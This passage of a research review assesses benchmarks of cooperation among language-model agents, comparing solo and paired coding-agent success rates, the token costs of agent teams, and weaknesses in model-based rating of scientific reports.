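The ratings also have weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated every report, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated a subset. Their ratings correlated at 0.88 for quality and 0.83 for completeness but only 0.59 for accuracy, which matters most in a scientific report. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy ratings differed from those of human experts by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale, whereas the O-Ring effect on accuracy is about a tenth of a point. Random errors average out over many reports, but a preference for the style of certain model families would still bias the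 results.

The shared budget was meant to reward restraint, but it rarely ran short. At the study's prices, Llama 3.3 70B used about nine cents' worth of tokens per run, and 39 of the 41 models averaged less than $0.50, the smallest budget. In the earlier version, the size of the budget had no detectable effect on any rating. The science task is therefore a weak test of whether models that conserve shared resources in games also do so at work, and the O-Ring result probably has another explanation.

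A more basic problem is that the researchers did not compare the teams with single agents doing the whole task. A model could produce good reports because it is good at data analysis, even if its copies work badly together. Controlling for scores on general tests removes some of the effect of this skill, but controlling for scores on a solo version of the same task would remove more.

### Pairs of coding agents

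*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. The researchers took 12 open-source software libraries and wrote sets of new features that could all be added to the same version of the code. In each of 652 tasks, two copies of a model work in separate workspaces, and each is told only about the feature it has to add. They can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent gets both features, so the total work is the same.

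The retention column gives the share of solo performance that survives in pairs, averaged over levels of task difficulty:

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

The models rank in the same order alone and in pairs, so the pair scores by themselves mostly measure coding ability. Retention gives a different order, and Khatua and colleagues conclude from it that coding ability does not predict coordination ability. Five models are too few to establish that, and Qwen3 30B's high retention means little because it solved so few tasks alone. MiniMax-M2's result is more informative because it solved far more tasks alone than Qwen3-Coder did, but almost the same number in pairs.

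Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not raise their success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 28% of tasks with or without messages. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function. They exchanged ten messages about which lines each would edit but never agreed on a default value, and one agent reported the wrong value.

Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but did not account for the partner's code in its own work. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange information, for example by leaving a question unanswered. Avoiding these mistakes is plausibly part of a cooperative ability that would matter outside coding, but the study did not test whether the same models make them in other kinds of work.

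Larger teams did worse. On 46 easier tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If every extra agent also brought an extra feature, success would fall somewhat even without any coordination problem. Assuming features fail independently, a 69% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four, but the actual decline was steeper. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan physical tasks together, found a milder decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. The stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were comparatively stable.

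### Newer models

Coding agents have improved a great deal since CooperBench, but pairs still lose much of what one agent can do. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three newer open-weight models. In complementary tasks, the two agents' code has to fit together, for example by using the same data format. In contradictory tasks, the two requests call for different changes to the same code, although a single solution can satisfy both. The table gives success rates, with the open-weight results averaged over two coding scaffolds:

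| Condition | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

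The fall from 62% to 16% does not measure cooperative ability, because those agents did not know they had a partner. Mediratta and colleagues also kept only those contradictory tasks in which merging two correct solutions fails, so agents working separately were bound to do badly. The results for agents that could exchange messages are more relevant. These agents could have told each other their requests, but they recovered little of the loss on contradictory tasks. They did much better when the researchers gave each agent both requests, although either agent could then have attempted the whole job alone.

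Pairs of agents that worked in turns did nearly as well as one agent, since the second agent could see the first one's code. The models therefore mainly had difficulty combining work done at the same time. When Claude Opus 4.8 failed alone, the cause was nearly always faulty code. In 58% of pairs' failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two worked.

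The scaffold affected the ranking here too. On complementary tasks with messages, GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded 69% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 54% in OpenAI's Codex, while Qwen3.8 Flash Next succeeded 59% of the time in Claude Code and 70% in Codex. DeepSeek V4 Flash did best in both, but an evaluator choosing between the other two models would pick GLM in Claude Code and Qwen in Codex.

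General capability may explain more of the loss from teamwork than CooperBench suggests. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve when it has all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the same model. The weakest models lost about half their solo score, and more capable models lost steadily less. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, such as finding a path through a map, and least on puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints.

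This pattern fits the hypothesis that cooperation scores mostly measure general capability, but it doesn't rule out a separate ability, because two models of equal capability might still differ in how much performance they lose. Sun and colleagues recovered a substantial part of the loss by telling agents to state only known facts, question their partner, combine both views and recheck the answer. Some of the measured weakness therefore came from a lack of instructions.

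### Counting the tokens

A team can also score well without cooperating well, because several agents use more computing than one. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by converting a team's token use into the number of independent agents that could run on the same number of tokens. It then compares the team with one agent, with a majority vote among that many agents, and with the chance that at least one of them is right.

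Suppose one agent answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. A team of three agents debates each question and gets 70% right, but uses as many tokens as nine agents answering separately. If those nine agents' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 73% of the time, so the debate would be a poor use of the tokens. In practice, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting less effective, so researchers have to measure the vote's accuracy rather than calculate it.

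At least one of the nine agents would be right almost every time. No method of choosing among their separate answers can beat that rate, because it can choose a correct answer only if an agent gave one. A team that beats that rate must have produced correct answers through what its members told each other.

He and colleagues found that the benefit of teamwork depends on who has the information. When every agent saw the whole question, none of three existing team methods beat a vote that used the same number of tokens on any of six benchmarks. In another test, they divided the decisive facts among four agents and gave all of them other facts that pointed to a wrong answer. Agents that passed on their facts were right 96% of the time and used about as many tokens as six agents working separately. The chance that at least one of six separate agents would be right was only 65%. Two rounds of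 debate used more tokens and reached only 69%, because agents shared conclusions drawn from partial facts.

Passing on facts did improve results, but this is weak evidence that the model has a cooperative ability, because the separate agents lacked facts they needed and the researchers' rules specified what team members should send. When the agents could choose which member would read the messages, they reached 68% and used as many tokens as about 21 separate agents. Roughly two-thirds of the tokens went to organising and waiting.

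Pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents that were unaware of each other used about 17% more tokens than one agent on contradictory tasks, so extra computing for the solo agent cannot explain the pairs' lower score. In the science task, however, average use ranged from about 33,000 tokens per run for one model to 668,000 for another, so part of what the games seem to predict could be how much text a model reads and writes.

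A better test of criterion validity would combine these designs. Kumar and colleagues have game scores and Khatua and colleagues have a solo comparison, but neither study has both. Researchers could run the six games on several dozen models from different developers, then measure how much of its solo performance each model keeps in a team with the same number of tokens. They should fit the prediction on some model families and test it on others, with and without the game scores. If the game scores improved predictions for the other families, an employer could learn something about teamwork from them that ordinary capability tests do not measure.
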